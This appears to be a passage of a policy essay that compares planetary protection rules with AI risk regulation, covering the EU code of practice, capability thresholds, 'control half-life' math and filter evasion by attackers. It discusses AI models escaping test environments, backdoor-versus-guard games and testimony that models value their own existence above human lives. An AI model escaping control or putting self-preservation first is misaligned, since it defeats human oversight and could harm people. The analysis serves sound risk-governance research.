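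The paper suggests that regulators require developers to model risks, have independent experts audit the results, and compare them with limits set beforehand. It leaves the choice of limits to policymakers. It also reports that all five industries it studied, including aviation and nuclear power, combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. NASA obtained such a guarantee for Europa by sending the Galileo spacecraft into Jupiter. Similar guarantees are hard to give for current AI models, because developers train them on data instead of specifying how they work, and can't fully explain their behaviour.

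*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but lack the quantitative definition needed for consistent enforcement. "Meaningful uplift" refers to the help that a model might give someone making a biological weapon. The paper also describes the tradition of banning chemical and biological weapons, which treats some risks as intolerable whatever their probability.

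These papers show how someone could produce an estimate, which answers the claim that no method exists. But the forum objected that AI has no reliable estimates, and combining expert judgements doesn't make them reliable. The Stanford estimate for Viking, which also combined judgements about separate steps, had the same weakness.

### What the EU code asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. Its safety chapter (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires signatories to describe and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again. In the fourth commitment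 (in the Institute's *AI Act Documents*), they agree to base the decision "whether or not to proceed" on the result.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must define risk tiers in advance, in measurable terms based on capabilities, but may choose what level of risk is acceptable. The code does mention probability distributions, but as something companies may use to forecast when one of their models will pass the highest tier that their existing models have reached.

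CSET considers the advance commitment critical because it stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. But the code lets companies update their frameworks if they record what changed and why. A company could therefore relax its criteria when a model was about to fail them, much as Europa Clipper's planners changed their inputs.

The code also calls for companies to use safety measures that are often at least "state of the art". For Mars samples, the European Science Foundation's group paired a similar rule with a fixed minimum standard, whereas under the code each company sets its own minimum.

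In practice, companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds and don't estimate the actual risk, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. METR, which evaluates AI models, offers a template that places a model in the unacceptable tier for cyber offence if it can carry out sophisticated attacks on its own. The template lists the probability of harm as a factor for developers to consider but gives no figure for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the code with eight companies' practices, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from spring 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and Google DeepMind's had reached version 3.0 by September 2025.

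### Spore counts and capability tests

*Interplanetary Risk Regulation* treats planetary protection, space debris and space weather as problems of regulating risk. The works on AI discussed above take their comparisons mainly from aviation, nuclear power and the *Challenger* accident. None of them makes the comparison between planetary protection and AI that follows.

Like spore counts, capability tests replace a risk nobody can calculate with something measurable. They also leave less room for convenient assumptions. If a model can design a dangerous pathogen, its developer can't keep it under a capability threshold by assuming that few people would misuse it.

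NASA prescribes the spore test, but AI developers often choose their own tests and pass marks. The OECD's account lists how to make thresholds harder to game among its open questions. AI test scores are also harder to interpret than spore counts. Engineers can at least use spore counts to compare landers bound for the same kind of site, but nobody has shown that halving a model's test score halves the risk it poses.

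AI proxies can also go out of date quickly. Under the AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected the rules to cover about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that better algorithms may let developers build high-risk systems with less computing. The limit of 300,000 spores has stayed useful for longer because spores have not become more capable since the Viking missions.

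### Limits on escape

The one-in-a-million limit for Mars samples covers the chance that a particle escapes, so engineers don't have to estimate the harm it would do. Similarly, *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* (2026) reports that planners of the European mission met the one-in-ten-thousand limit for Europa by considering only the chance that the spacecraft would hit it, to avoid lengthy analyses of what would happen after an impact.

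An AI developer could do the same for a model that it keeps to itself, such as one too dangerous to sell. It could set a limit on the yearly chance that someone steals the model or that the model escapes from an isolated test environment, and count either event as a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe by those routes would then be no higher than the chance of theft or escape.

A limit on the probability of release doesn't work for a model that the company releases deliberately, because that probability is then 1 and the limit doesn't address harm. Planetary protection has the same problem with human missions. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (2026) discusses microbes that crews would take to Mars on purpose, and predicts that the rules will have to "drastically adapt". For products that people intend to use, regulators have to estimate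 what happens after release.

A limit on escape also needs a precise definition of escape. The limit for Mars samples specifies even the size of the particle, whereas in the AI wargames a third model decided whether the AI had escaped. Even a limit with clearly defined terms can be misapplied. Viking's planners applied a limit of one in ten thousand to the probability of contamination, but the paper on microbes for Mars gives it, apparently by mistake, as a limit on the probability of growth. A limit on "loss of control", a much vaguer term, would be easier to misapply.

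### Safety records and shared flaws

The Compton constant covers one attempt to oversee a stronger system. Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if such attempts recur at intervals of τ and a single failure is permanent. If p is the chance of failure each time, then:

chance of still having control after time t = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

They call the time at which this chance falls to one half the control half-life. Their formula treats each attempt as independent of the others. Harrison and North objected to the same assumption about microbes on Mars. The table compares independence with the opposite extreme, in which an oversight method either always works or always fails and nobody knows which:

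| Chance of failure per attempt, with one attempt a year | Half-life if independent | Control after 50 years if independent | Control after 50 years if fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6.6 years | 0.5% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 61% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 99.5% | 99.99% |

The risk is probably partly shared across attempts and partly independent. If it is mostly shared, the first attempt is the most dangerous, and each success makes the next more likely. A regulator who multiplied the yearly risk by 50 would then overstate the total risk over 50 years.

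Past safety is reassuring only if conditions stay the same. Mars changes little between missions, so a microbe's failure to grow on one mission is evidence about the next. But AI developers keep building more capable systems, and a method that controlled the last system may fail on the next for a new reason. A million conversations with copies of one model also aren't a million independent tests, because the copies are identical and one flaw may affect every conversation when the right circumstances arise.

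### Dividing a total among developers

Russell's figure, like COSPAR's limit for each planet, is a total, and it covers the whole human race for one year. If ten developers shared it equally, each would have a limit of one in a billion to divide among its models.

No existing body divides a total risk limit among AI companies. Under the EU code, each company decides what risk is acceptable. If ten companies each accept a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the total is about 1 percent a year. A company could meet its own criteria without knowing the combined risk.

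The Soviet Union's secrecy also has a parallel in AI. According to PC Gamer, Russell testified that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had described a race that companies "couldn't pull out of". A developer might argue that its precautions are pointless if a rival will cause the disaster anyway. Sagan and colleagues' answer to Murray implies that a 20 percent chance of a rival doing so would reduce the value of the precautions by only about a fifth.

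But their argument assumed that one country's caution didn't make the other careless. A cautious AI company may lose customers to a less careful one, which could then build the more powerful system. If so, the precautions lose more than a fifth of their value, and a shared limit is worth more to the cautious company than one it sets only for itself.

### Hazards that respond

People who want to misuse an AI model can look for gaps in its safeguards, whereas spores can't change their behaviour to survive heating. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 10,000. If the model received ten such requests a year by accident, the chance of a miss in a year would be about 1 in 1,000. An attacker who sent 10,000 independently varied requests would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. The filter's error rate is the same in both cases, so a test that measures only the error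 rate can't establish the risk.

The AI system may respond as well. Russell testified that there is qualitative evidence of models valuing their own existence above human lives. Counting spores does not change how they behave, but Touzet and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere. A developer who measures a low failure rate in tests therefore has to argue that the rate would also hold in use.

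Greater ability doesn't always favour the attacker. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more from greater ability than guards did, mainly because they wrote more programs that worked. The backdoors that worked were no harder for guards to detect.

Planetary protection has little experience with hazards of this kind, and even the European Science Foundation's study of Mars samples did not cover human factors.
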